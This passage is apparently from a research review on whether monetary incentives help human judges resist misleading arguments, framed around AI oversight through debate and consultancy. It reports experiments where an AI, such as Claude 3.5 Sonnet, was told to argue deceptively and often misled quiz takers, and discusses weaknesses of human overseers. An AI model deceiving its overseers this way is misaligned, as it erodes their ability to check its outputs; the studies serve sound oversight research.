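The researchers made the change because judges were reporting more confidence than expected. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to look indecisive, or because they thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. So along with the new amounts, the researchers sent a note saying that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly and that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task. They also promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining a lot.

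### Fewer mistakes and fewer right answers

Judges abstained much more often after the change.

| What the judge had seen | Scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | Original | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Story and quotations | Later | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Arguments as well | Original | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
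| Arguments as well | Later | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Counter-arguments as well | Original | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Counter-arguments as well | Later | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

On the first verdict with arguments, judges made about a third fewer mistakes under the later scheme. This doesn't show that the new incentives made them harder to mislead, because they also abstained more often. Wrong answers fell by 7.1 percentage points, but right answers fell by 12.2. When Parrish and colleagues left out the abstentions, they found no significant effect of the pay scheme on accuracy.

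If the questions were equally hard before and after the change, these figures suggest that about 63% of the answers judges withheld would have been right (12.2 out of 19.3). We would expect this if judges stopped answering when their confidence was between 57% and 71%, as the new bonuses encouraged them to. The close match is partly luck, since the same calculation gives 50% for verdicts after the counter-arguments and 77% for judges who saw no arguments. Still, judges seem to have responded sensibly to the new scheme by withholding more of their doubtful answers, although they were no better at telling which answer was right.

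Whether that is an improvement depends on how the verdicts are used. The judges gave up about 1.7 right answers for every wrong one they avoided. An overseer who can send abstentions to a second reviewer might accept this, especially if a wrong verdict could put a dangerous system into use. An AI company that needs thousands of ratings for training might prefer the original scheme.

A better test of whether judges became harder to mislead is how much harm the arguments did under each scheme. Under the original bonuses, the error rate on first verdicts was 3.3 points higher for judges who saw arguments than for judges who saw only the story and quotations. Under the later bonuses, it was 0.4 points lower. The researchers suggest that arguments may be more harmful when little is at stake. This is the study's most encouraging sign that better incentives can protect judges from bad arguments,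 but neither the original harm nor its disappearance was statistically significant.

The new bonuses also gave judges less reason to read carefully instead of abstaining, though the results don't reveal this drawback. Suppose careful reading would raise a judge's confidence from 50% to 90%. Under the original scheme, she could earn 15 cents by abstaining or expect 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 60 = 48 cents after reading, so reading was worth 33 cents to her. Under the later scheme, she could earn 20 cents by abstaining or expect 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 55 = 35 cents after reading, so reading was worth only 15 cents. Even so, these judges don't seem to have become less accurate on the questions they answered.

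### Did the money cause the change?

We can't tell from this experiment how much of the extra caution came from the bonuses. Every judge switched to the new scheme, so we can only compare earlier and later work by the same people. By the later rounds, the judges had more practice and had seen what they earned on each question. Before each new round, they also heard how accurate they had been. Any of these could have taught an overconfident judge to abstain.

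The researchers' promise that a long run of abstentions wouldn't count against judges may have mattered more than the money. Under the old bonuses, a judge who was 60% sure could expect to earn about one cent more by answering than by abstaining. Under the new ones, she could expect to earn about six cents less. That is a small sum compared with the risk of losing the job, and the researchers had already dropped half of the original 32 judges for doing worse in the pilot. Before the promise, a judge who remembered this might well have feared that abstaining repeatedly would count against her.

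The researchers also used only 16 judges, chosen from 144 applicants based on their written answers and work experience, and then their pilot results. Such capable people may be better than most at recognising their own doubts. A cleaner experiment would give every judge the same note and randomly assign half to each set of bonuses.

### Judges who wanted the money and believed the lie

Experiments on persuasion usually offer every judge the same reward, so they can't show whether the reward made judges harder to mislead. They can only show that people fall for false arguments even when it costs them money.

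*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. (This Liu is not the one who led the detective-story study.) In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Some questions were ordinary trivia, some offered an invented name as the wrong answer, and others asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the software randomly told the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might or might not be helpful.

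| Quiz taker's partner | Followed an honest partner | Followed a deceptive partner | Accuracy with a deceptive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 85.1% | 35.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right and about 30% wrong, so Claude didn't persuade everyone in the 45.7%. Accuracy fell by about 15 points with a deceptive Claude and 8 with a deceptive human, which is a better measure of the harm. Claude was also more persuasive than humans when it was honest, and its honest help raised accuracy to 82.4%.

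The quiz takers had only a weak incentive to answer correctly. The researchers paid each person £5 and gave £10 prizes to the most accurate, with 50 prizes for the 708 people who had a partner and 25 for the 180 who worked alone. The prizes averaged about 71 pence per person with a partner and £1.39 per person without one, so the group that faced the lies had less to gain by resisting them. People who thought they had already made too many mistakes to win also had little reason to keep trying.

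The study had no group without a reward, so it can't show what the prizes achieved. But people did become harder to mislead while their pay stayed the same. Quiz takers became less likely to follow a deceptive Claude by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points between the first and the tenth. They followed an honest Claude almost as readily at the end as at the start. This looks like better judgment and not just growing suspicion, though the researchers didn't plan the analysis in advance. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. These figures include good advice as well as bad, and the difference looks more like suspicion. Human persuaders lost no influence as the quiz went on.

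The detective-story study raises the same problem. Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for naming the real culprit. Their rewrites still moved verdicts by 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four kinds of rewriting ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The software also made judges spend a minimum time on each speech, which left less careless reading for a bonus to correct.

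Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of the rewrites but harder to interpret, because there were only four stories and the same side always spoke first in a given story. The two stories in which the side accusing the real culprit spoke first may have been easier to solve.

A follow-up study could pay half the judges the 50-cent bonus and compare how far the rewrites move each group. The original estimate, from 369 judges, is uncertain by almost six points either way. By a rough calculation, the follow-up would need about 5,000 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the bonus halved the rewrites' effect. Finding no difference with 200 judges on each scheme would be very weak evidence that the bonus doesn't help.

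### More cautious or more discerning?

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of incentives and overreliance, noted that little research had explored how incentives work when people make decisions with AI advice. The few experiments that vary the stakes mostly report how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. This number can fall because judges trust the AI less in general or because they get better at spotting its mistakes.

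Let h be the share of right AI answers that she accepts, f her false positive rate, and r the share of the AI's answers that are right. Her accuracy is

r × h + (1 − r) × (1 − f)

A judge who becomes more cautious accepts fewer right answers (lower h) and fewer wrong ones (lower f). Getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones lowers f without lowering h, or raises h without raising f. Suppose a judge starts by accepting 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If a bonus made her more cautious, she might accept 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If it made her more discerning, she might still accept 90% of the right answers but only 50% of the wrong ones.

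| Judge | Accuracy if the AI is right 10% of the time | If right 50% of the time | If right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 45% | 65% | 85% |
| More cautious | 53% | 65% | 77% |
| More discerning | 54% | 70% | 86% |

An experiment can show that a bonus improved judgment only if it includes many right and many wrong answers and reports how judges did on each. If the AI is nearly always wrong, a judge who is only more cautious scores almost as well as one who can tell right answers from wrong ones, so the bonus seems to work either way. Extra caution makes the judge worse when the AI is usually right.

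### Fifty cents a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes picked the wrong exit. They argued that people who follow a wrong AI may be making a reasonable choice about how to use their time. If following the AI gives a probability r of being right, checking its answer raises that to a, and checking costs c in time and tedium, then checking is worthwhile when

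b × (a − r) > c

where b is the bonus. Suppose the AI is right four times in five and tracing the route always settles the question. With a 50-cent bonus, checking is worth 10 cents. With a one-cent bonus, it is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would trace a difficult maze for that.

In one of their experiments, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They followed wrong AI suggestions less often for the larger bonus. The researchers report a difference of 0.93 on the scale of their statistical model (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If this is a difference in log-odds, as the size of their other estimates suggests, the larger bonus cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by about 60%.

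This is the clearest case of money making people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. However, every participant worked for both bonuses, and one cent looks worse to somebody who has just earned 50 cents or expects to. The researchers chose this design because people judge a gain against a reference point. The contrast could have made the one-cent half feel hardly worth the effort, as the tiny bonus in Haifa may have done. The effect might have been smaller if two separate groups had each been offered one of the bonuses.

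The measure also covers only the mazes on which the AI was wrong, so people could in principle have improved their score by distrusting the AI on every maze. That seems unlikely here, because anyone who traces the route finds out whether the AI was right. Extra effort on a maze should therefore help people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas a judge who sees only a dishonest adviser's case for the gold watch has no comparable way to check it.

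Making the AI's answer easier to check had a larger effect than paying people more. Half the participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. They differed from those who saw only its chosen exit by 2.47 on the same scale, compared with a difference of 0.93 for a fifty-fold increase in the bonus. In another experiment, the display turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion.

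Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) in which the stakes made no difference to how much people trusted a model. But a person can trust a model as much as before and still check its answers more carefully because more money depends on them.

### Paying people to ignore bad advice

The largest experiments of this kind appeared in July 2026. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could type an answer or say "I don't know". In three of the experiments, with about 800 people each, they randomly decided who could see AI advice and who had money at stake. Participants with money at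 stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

The table covers the people who had AI advice.

| Experiment | Stakes | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| Advice on request | Yes | 17% | 2% | 81% |
| Advice on request, with stakes restated at each question | No | 11% | 2% | 87% |
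| Advice on request, with stakes restated at each question | Yes | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| Advice always on screen, with stakes restated at each question | No | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| Advice always on screen, with stakes restated at each question | Yes | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Having money at stake reduced wrong answers by 8 to 13 points in all three experiments, and at least 5 points of that drop came from people giving the right answer instead. Where advice came only on request, people with money at stake asked for it less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3, in the second experiment). In the third experiment, people couldn't avoid the advice and right answers rose just as much, so some of them must have read the AI's answer and rejected it.

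The researchers didn't record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere. But in the second and third experiments, the stakes made no difference to how many answers people without AI advice got right. If money had led many people to search the web, that group should have improved too.

But the stakes recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost with AI advice. Without advice or stakes, people got about 28% of questions right. People with both lost about six cents a question on average, so they would have done better financially by answering "I don't know" every time, which cost nothing.

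Their confidence helps to explain this. Under this scheme, answering pays when a person is more than 50% sure. In the first of the three experiments, people with advice and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If we treat that as a probability, they expected to gain nearly five cents a question, although only 17% of their answers were right. The penalty gave them a reason to withhold answers they doubted, but the AI's advice had removed much of their doubt. People without advice, whose confidence averaged 38 with stakes, declined to answer ten times as often.

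These experiments can't distinguish judges who were more discerning from judges who were only more cautious, because the AI was almost never right and anybody who trusted it less was bound to do better. The results therefore belong in the first column of the table of cautious and discerning judges. With an AI that was right nine times in ten, the same loss of trust might have lowered accuracy. The researchers made the AI unreliable on purpose, so that following it would not be a sensible policy.

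Marcoccia and colleagues summarise related experiments in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the problem.

### Fact-checking real AI output

An experiment at Google DeepMind came closer to the work of an actual AI rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked Prolific workers to decide whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The workers could search the web, and some also had help from an AI fact-checker. The false sentences were mistakes Gemini had made in reply to ordinary requests, not errors written to fool the workers.

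The researchers measured overreliance by comparing workers who had the fact-checker's help with workers who didn't, on the sentences it got wrong. They made the same comparison on the sentences it got right, so they could tell whether workers were wary of the fact-checker in general or could recognize when it was wrong.

As with the mazes, what the AI displayed affected how well people caught its mistakes. The researchers tested several versions of the fact-checker on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. When it showed only its search results and quotations from web pages, workers' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where its verdict was right. Where its verdict was wrong, workers got 64.0% right, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence didn't mislead them. Showing the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well made workers trust it more, but no better at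 telling when it was wrong. Their accuracy reached 86% where the verdict was right, but was significantly lower than that of unaided workers where it was wrong.

The workers also improved with practice. Between the first and last rounds of the study, which drew on the same pool of people, their accuracy without AI help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of the gain may have come from weaker workers dropping out, but practice also helped in the experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed. As the workers got better, the quotations stopped helping them, and the version of the fact-checker that showed its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were on their own.

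## Does pay help people resist false claims and lies in other settings?

Political scientists and psychologists have often paid some people for accuracy, offered others no bonus, and compared how many false answers each group gave. Most AI oversight experiments lack this comparison. Payment narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions, but it did little to reduce people's tendency to believe claims they had seen before. Economists have also paid people to spot liars, and most of those paid did only slightly better than chance.

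### Partisans and the economy

Americans' answers to factual questions often depend on which party holds the White House. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, at the end of Republican Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a national survey that year, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had got better since 1980, compared with about 30% of strong Democrats.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether partisans believe such answers or give them only to support their party. In 2004 and 2008, they asked representative samples of Americans five questions about the economy, such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. A randomly chosen group earned $1 for each right answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008, another group got no bonus but read a message about how important it was to answer accurately. Time limits of about a minute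 per question made it hard to look up the answers.

The researchers measured partisan bias as the gap between mistakes that flattered a person's own party and mistakes that didn't. George W. Bush was president in both years, so overstating economic problems usually counted as flattering for a Democrat and unflattering for a Republican.

| Group | Wrong, flattering | Right | Wrong, unflattering | Bias |
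|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years, no incentive | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
| Both years, paid | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |
| 2008, no incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| 2008, paid $2 | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |
| 2008, accuracy message | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |

Over the two years, money cut the bias almost in half and raised the share of right answers by about four percentage points. The 2008 message reduced bias as much as $2 did, but hardly changed the share of right answers. People who read it made fewer flattering mistakes but more unflattering ones, so measuring only bias would have made them seem better informed.

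Incentives also made no difference to people who knew little about politics. Among people without an incentive, those who knew more were more biased, presumably because they cared more about their party, but this pattern disappeared among people with an incentive. The more knowledgeable people seem to have known enough to answer more fairly, but needed a reason to use that knowledge. Mentioning President Bush in the questions roughly halved the effect of the incentives, although this could easily be due to chance.

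### Cheering or believing?

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, call this behaviour partisan cheerleading. In two experiments, small payments for right answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They concluded that the parties' apparent disagreement about facts may be mostly illusory, and that people often know when they don't know the answer.

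A simple model shows what money can change here. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a Democrat gets satisfaction worth v cents from choosing the one that makes a Republican president look bad. She thinks that answer has probability p of being right. With a bonus of b for a right answer, she expects p × b + v from cheering and (1 − p) × b from giving the other answer, so she stops cheering when

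b × (1 − 2p) > v

Suppose v is 20 cents and the bonus for a correct answer is $1. If she thinks the partisan answer is 30% likely to be right, she expects to earn 40 cents more from the other answer, so she gives that one. If she thinks it is 45% likely, she expects to earn only 10 cents more from the other answer, so she keeps cheering. Paying her 70 cents for "don't know" would then stop her, since cheering is worth 45 + 20 = 65 cents to her. But if she thinks the partisan answer is 80% likely to be right, the bonus gives her another reason to choose it.

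If a bonus shrinks the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, some of the original answers may have been partisan cheering, as Bullock and colleagues argue. Prior and colleagues suggest that the bonus may instead lead people to guess more carefully. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume it is high because a Republican is president. With $2 at stake, she may notice that this is a poor way to guess and try a better one. The money has then changed what she believes, if only because she had no settled belief before the question. Researchers can't tell from the survey answers whether she changed her guess this way or knew the truth all along and hid it.

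Paid people may also just be giving the answer they expect the experimenter to mark correct. The accuracy message is evidence against this being the full explanation, because it reduced bias without paying anybody to match the experimenter's answers. Under either explanation, payment could reduce bias without changing firmly held false beliefs, and a judge persuaded by a good argument for a wrong answer may hold such a belief.

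### A dollar for judging headlines

Four experiments with 3,364 Americans tested whether pay helps people tell true news from false. In the first, 462 people judged whether 16 headlines were accurate. Eight headlines were true and eight were false, and four of each suited Democrats and four suited Republicans. Some participants could earn 50 cents for 13 right answers or $1 for 15. They got 11.0 right on average, compared with 10.4 for those without a bonus, and their bias towards headlines that suited their own party was 31% smaller.

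Nearly all the improvement came from the true headlines. With a bonus, people accepted 52% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 38% without one. Across all four experiments combined, the bonus had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, whichever party they suited. Belief rose for all eight true headlines and didn't fall significantly for any of the eight false ones.

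The participants became more discerning because they accepted more true claims, but their rate of accepting false ones hardly changed. An overseer most wants to reduce that false positive rate. A bonus may therefore make judges fairer to unwelcome truths without helping them reject persuasive wrong answers.

Showing the names of news outlets next to the headlines may have made the bonus more effective. In the third experiment, the bonus raised the average score by about 0.5 headlines when people could see where each story came from, and by less than 0.2 when they couldn't. Neither gain was statistically significant, nor was the difference between them, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, paid participants were partly relying on outlets they trusted, and people judging an anonymous AI debater would have no similar cue.

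In the second experiment, some people earned money for predicting which headlines their party would like. On average, people with only the accuracy bonus got 11.0 headlines right, those with both bonuses 10.4, and those with neither 10.0. Adding the reward for predicting popularity therefore undid more than half of the accuracy bonus's improvement.

The fourth experiment included a message about the value of accuracy, with a promise of feedback but no money. It raised acceptance of true headlines that suited the other party from 35% to 44%, while the bonus raised it to 49%. The message didn't significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

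### Claims people have met before

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have already read or heard it, which psychologists call the truth effect. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite experiments in which the effect persisted when the statement contradicted what people knew, when the experimenters told them it was false, or when a reliable source advised them. They also cite evidence that people underestimate how much repetition affects them. This makes the effect hard to correct for, however much money is at stake.

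Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, recruited 321 people on a German campus. Participants read 60 trivia statements, such as the false claim that Adelaide is Australia's oldest city, for 1.5 seconds each. They knew half of the statements were false. They then judged those 60 and 60 new ones. Two groups gained money for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one.

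| Gain or loss per answer | Right answers | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.5% | 3.8 seconds |
| 5 cents | 51.3% | 4.3 seconds |
| 10 cents | 52.1% | 4.2 seconds |

As with the month's pay in Nairobi, people with money at stake took longer but did no better. Across all three groups, participants called 63% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones. The gap was 13.4 percentage points without a bonus and 12.1 with one. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, and it stopped being statistically significant when they left out two people who answered "false" every time. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite an experiment by Brashier and Rand (2021) in which paying for one randomly chosen judgment out of 16 didn't reduce the effect either.

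The timing of the bonus may have mattered. Participants knew from the start that they could earn up to €6 or €12, but they learned how to earn it only after reading the first 60 statements. Jalbert and colleagues (2020) found that warning people about false statements reduced the truth effect only if the warning came before people first read the statements. A bonus may likewise come too late to help a judge who learns about it after reading the AI's argument.

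A bigger problem with treating this as a test of whether money can overcome repetition is that half of the repeated statements were true, so someone who knew nothing and believed all of them would still be right half the time. Relying on repetition cost people money only because repetition had a slightly larger effect on false statements than on true ones (13.6 points compared with 11.5). By a rough calculation, that difference caused less than one extra mistake in 60 repeated statements and cost the average person about 13 cents, even in the group with the higher stakes. So although the bonus rewarded accuracy, it gave people almost no reason to distrust familiar claims.

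A harder test would make most of the repeated statements false. It would also be closer to a debate in which a dishonest debater repeats the same claim in every round, although a debate judge would also hear someone contradict it.

### Paying people to spot liars

For *Mistakes, Overconfidence, and the Effect of Sharing on Detecting Lies*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) filmed people describing a news story for 30 seconds. Sometimes the speaker was looking at a real headline and picture from the *New York Times*, and sometimes the speaker saw a blank screen and had to invent the story. Speakers earned $10 if they convinced a viewer that the story was real.

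In the first experiment, 572 crowdworkers watched 20 videos each. The researchers picked one video at random and paid $5 if the viewer had judged it correctly, so each correct verdict was worth 25 cents on average. Viewers were right 50.4% of the time, or 51.2% if they knew that half the videos were lies. In a second experiment, 1,056 people judged eight videos each from a new set of 84, and $1 of their pay depended on one of those verdicts. They were right 53.2% of the time.

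Viewers overestimated their accuracy. They thought they had judged about 65% of the videos correctly, even though they could earn extra by estimating their score accurately. The researchers also let them choose the videos on which they would most like to bet another 25 cents, and they did no better than chance on those either. Letting them abstain wouldn't have helped much, because the verdicts they felt surest about were no more accurate than the rest.

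Part of the trouble was that viewers relied on the wrong signs. Speakers who used more words were more likely to be lying, but viewers were more likely to believe them. The judges in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn debates also favoured longer arguments, although length was unrelated to the truth in those debates. Watching more attentively might only make a viewer more aware of a misleading sign.

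In a third experiment, viewers chose a video to share with someone else. Some earned 50 cents if the other person watched it and it was true, while others earned 50 cents if the other person believed it. In both groups, about 60% of the shared videos were lies. Made-up stories may have been more entertaining, since a separate group who didn't know which videos were true usually picked a lie as the most interesting.

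In *How private is private information?*, Belot and van de Ven (2016) got better results from people who met face to face in Amsterdam. A seller drew a red or black card that the buyer couldn't see, then recommended a colour. The buyer earned €20 for choosing the card's real colour, while the seller earned €20 whenever the buyer chose red, so only sellers with a black card had a reason to lie.

When sellers recommended red, buyers were about 12 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if it was true. If half of those sellers were honest, buyers would be right about 56% of the time. For the quarter of decisions in which buyers felt most confident, the gap was 19 points, which would make them right about 60% of the time under the same assumption. Buyers in Amsterdam were therefore more accurate when they felt most confident, unlike participants in the video experiments.

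In half of the rounds, buyers had an extra 90 seconds to question the seller, but there was little sign that this helped. In an earlier study by Belot and others, viewers of a television game show could partly tell which contestants would keep a promise if the host had asked for it, but not if the contestant had volunteered it. Khan and colleagues' judges gained nothing from questioning the AI debaters, so being able to ask questions doesn't reliably help.

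Neither lie-detection experiment had an unpaid group, so they can't show whether paid observers do better or worse than unpaid ones. The nearest comparison is a review by Bond and DePaulo (2006), which found an average accuracy of 54% across lie-detection studies. Belot and van de Ven point out that most psychology studies of this kind didn't reward observers for accuracy. Paid observers in the two experiments scored between 50% and about 56%, so money doesn't seem to have made a large difference. But the lies, the speakers and the length of the meetings also differed between studies, which could easily hide a benefit or harm of a few percentage points.

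### Does a judge of AI have the same problem?

Pay seems most likely to help people who could tell what was true but didn't bother to work it out, or didn't want to say it. That fits the finding that politically knowledgeable partisans improved and less knowledgeable ones didn't. It fits the headline experiments less well, because we might expect people who knew enough to accept more true stories to reject more false ones too. The evidence comes from very different tasks, so this is a reasonable but untested guess about when pay will help.

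A judge deciding between the Kudos Room and the gold watch has no side to favor, so a bonus has less bias to correct. A bonus might do more when AIs argue about COVID-19 or climate change, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, because judges already have opinions they may want to defend. It might also help judges who misreport for other reasons, like those in the two-turn debates who avoided abstaining because they didn't want to look indecisive.

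The larger difference is that a partisan can try to recall the unemployment rate, while a judge who hasn't read the story has nothing to recall about Si Pond. In that respect, she is more like the people with little political knowledge, whom incentives didn't help. The false claim she faces is also harder to resist than a headline or a line of trivia, because it comes with reasons and quotations, and sometimes with an AI that can answer her objections. Claude answered the quiz takers' objections, and many of them accepted a wrong answer from it despite the prizes.

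A judge reading a written argument has some advantages over the people watching videos. She can reread a step, compare it with a quotation and notice what is missing, and in a debate her other adviser has a strong incentive to point out the gap. The viewers' failure to read a liar's face is therefore weak evidence about whether she could find the flaws in an argument. But in a consultancy where she can check neither the story nor the quotations, she can judge only by how convincing the adviser sounds. The viewers had little more than that, and they were still close to chance when paid 25 cents a verdict.

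## Should judges be paid for giving reasons?

An experimenter can pay judges for a rationale, meaning their written reasons, as well as for right answers. Suppose a judge is about to accept the gold watch as the sign of Si Pond's humility. She can copy out the adviser's argument if any written reason will do, but if she has to quote a sentence about his behaviour at the banquet, she will find that the adviser hasn't given her one.

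Crowdsourcing researchers have seen large gains in accuracy when they asked workers for reasons. But they rarely varied what they paid for them, and the mistakes in their studies were mostly honest.

### What earns the money?

The simplest scheme pays judges for the time a rationale takes. Judges then earn as much for a careless sentence as for a careful one, so they have a financial reason to write as little as the experimenter will accept. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found signs of this in a collection of explanations for answers to common-sense questions. One sentence, about rivers flowing through valleys, appeared in 119 of 1,221 entries, although it seemed to fit only one. A minimum word count encourages padding, and judges can now paste in AI-written text of any length.

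Researchers can also easily misjudge how long the work takes. For *ERASER* (2019), a set of tests for AI systems that give reasons, researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to mark all the evidence for an answer in a long document. They took 21 minutes on average, so they earned about $4.30 an hour, which the researchers hadn't intended.

Paying a judge for the quality of her rationale gives her a reason to write whatever kind of rationale the grader rewards. A grader who knows the story can check each claim, but a hurried one may reward length or a confident tone. Longer arguments did attract the judges in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn debates. But in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), where people rated how plausible an answer was before and after reading a rationale, longer rationales went with slightly smaller increases in plausibility, for right and wrong answers alike.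 A good grade also doesn't show that the judge chose her answer for the reasons she gave. She may have picked it on a hunch and then looked for reasons to support it.

The experimenter could instead pay the judge when her reasons improve somebody else's judgment. Suppose the Kudos Room is right, and a second judge starts at 50% on it, reads the first judge's reasons, and moves to 80%. Under the one-dollar quadratic rule, the second judge's score rises from 75 cents to 96 cents, and the first judge could earn the 21-cent difference. If the reasons moved the second judge to 80% on the watch, the score would fall to 36 cents, and the first judge would lose 39 cents.

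Because the quadratic rule is proper, a writer who is 70% sure expects to earn the most if her reader also ends up at 70%, so she has no reason to oversell her case. A fixed bonus whenever the reader chose the right answer would give her a reason, because she would expect to gain from any argument that pushed the reader firmly to her preferred side. Under either scheme, a writer who sincerely believes in the gold watch will try to convince her reader of it, and the experimenter needs an answer key to work out the payment. Paying writers for changing readers' minds without using a key would reward them for persuasion even when they are wrong.

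### A quotation from the page

The strongest evidence for asking judges for reasons comes from a study that paid nothing extra for them. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016), Mechanical Turk workers rated how relevant web pages were to a search, such as one about adopting a dog. In one version, workers gave only a rating. In another, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it. Each version paid 5 cents a rating and had five workers rate each of the same 700 pages. The researchers compared the workers' ratings with official ones.

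| Task | One worker right | Five workers combined right |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 86% |
| Rating and quotation | 80% | 92% |

The researchers calculated these figures without looking at the quotations, so the improvement came just from asking workers to provide them. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible quotation for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the task honestly. Workers may also have feared that somebody would check.

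Experienced workers needed little extra time to supply a quotation. In a pilot, the researchers paid 10 cents for a rating with a quotation and 5 cents for a rating alone, but experienced workers were about equally fast at both. In the main study, workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with a quotation and 27 without. They made up only 8% of the workers but did about half the work. Newcomers were much slower. In an earlier study of film reviews, annotators took twice as long when they also marked the supporting phrases.

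The quotation requirement might also have put off careless workers, who could easily find another task. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, checked whether it had attracted more experienced people. They had lost over half of the data by then, but in what remained, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among less experienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones. Experience therefore doesn't explain the gain, although careless people in both groups may still have left.

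Free-text explanations may not work as well as quotations. Kutlu and colleagues cite a 2017 image-labelling study in which asking workers to justify their answers did not by itself make them more accurate. Software can also check more easily whether a quotation appears on a page than whether an explanation makes sense.

McDonnell and colleagues also showed one worker's rating and quotation to four reviewers, who could see the page and change the rating. Accuracy was 78% for the first workers alone, 85% with one reviewer and 96% with all four combined. The researchers report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. This seems to describe the four reviewers together, because correcting 82% of the errors would raise accuracy from 78% to 96%.

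The researchers also used the quotations to filter workers. Dropping those whose quotations differed from everyone else's raised the accuracy of the combined ratings from 92% to 96%. But the same filter lowered accuracy in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a larger study with about 25,000 ratings. It could do real damage when an AI is trying to mislead the judges, because everybody who fell for the gold-watch argument might paste the same quotation from it, and the filter would then discard the one judge who had noticed the gap.

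The workers in these studies could search the whole page for evidence, but a judge in a consultancy may have only the quotations a dishonest adviser chose. She can meet the requirement by pasting one back, which takes little effort and gives her no new information.

### Knowing that you will have to explain yourself

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself "accountability". Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People tend to think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy and sound reasoning. People who know the audience's view tend to drift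 towards it, and people who have already committed to a position tend to look for ways to defend it.

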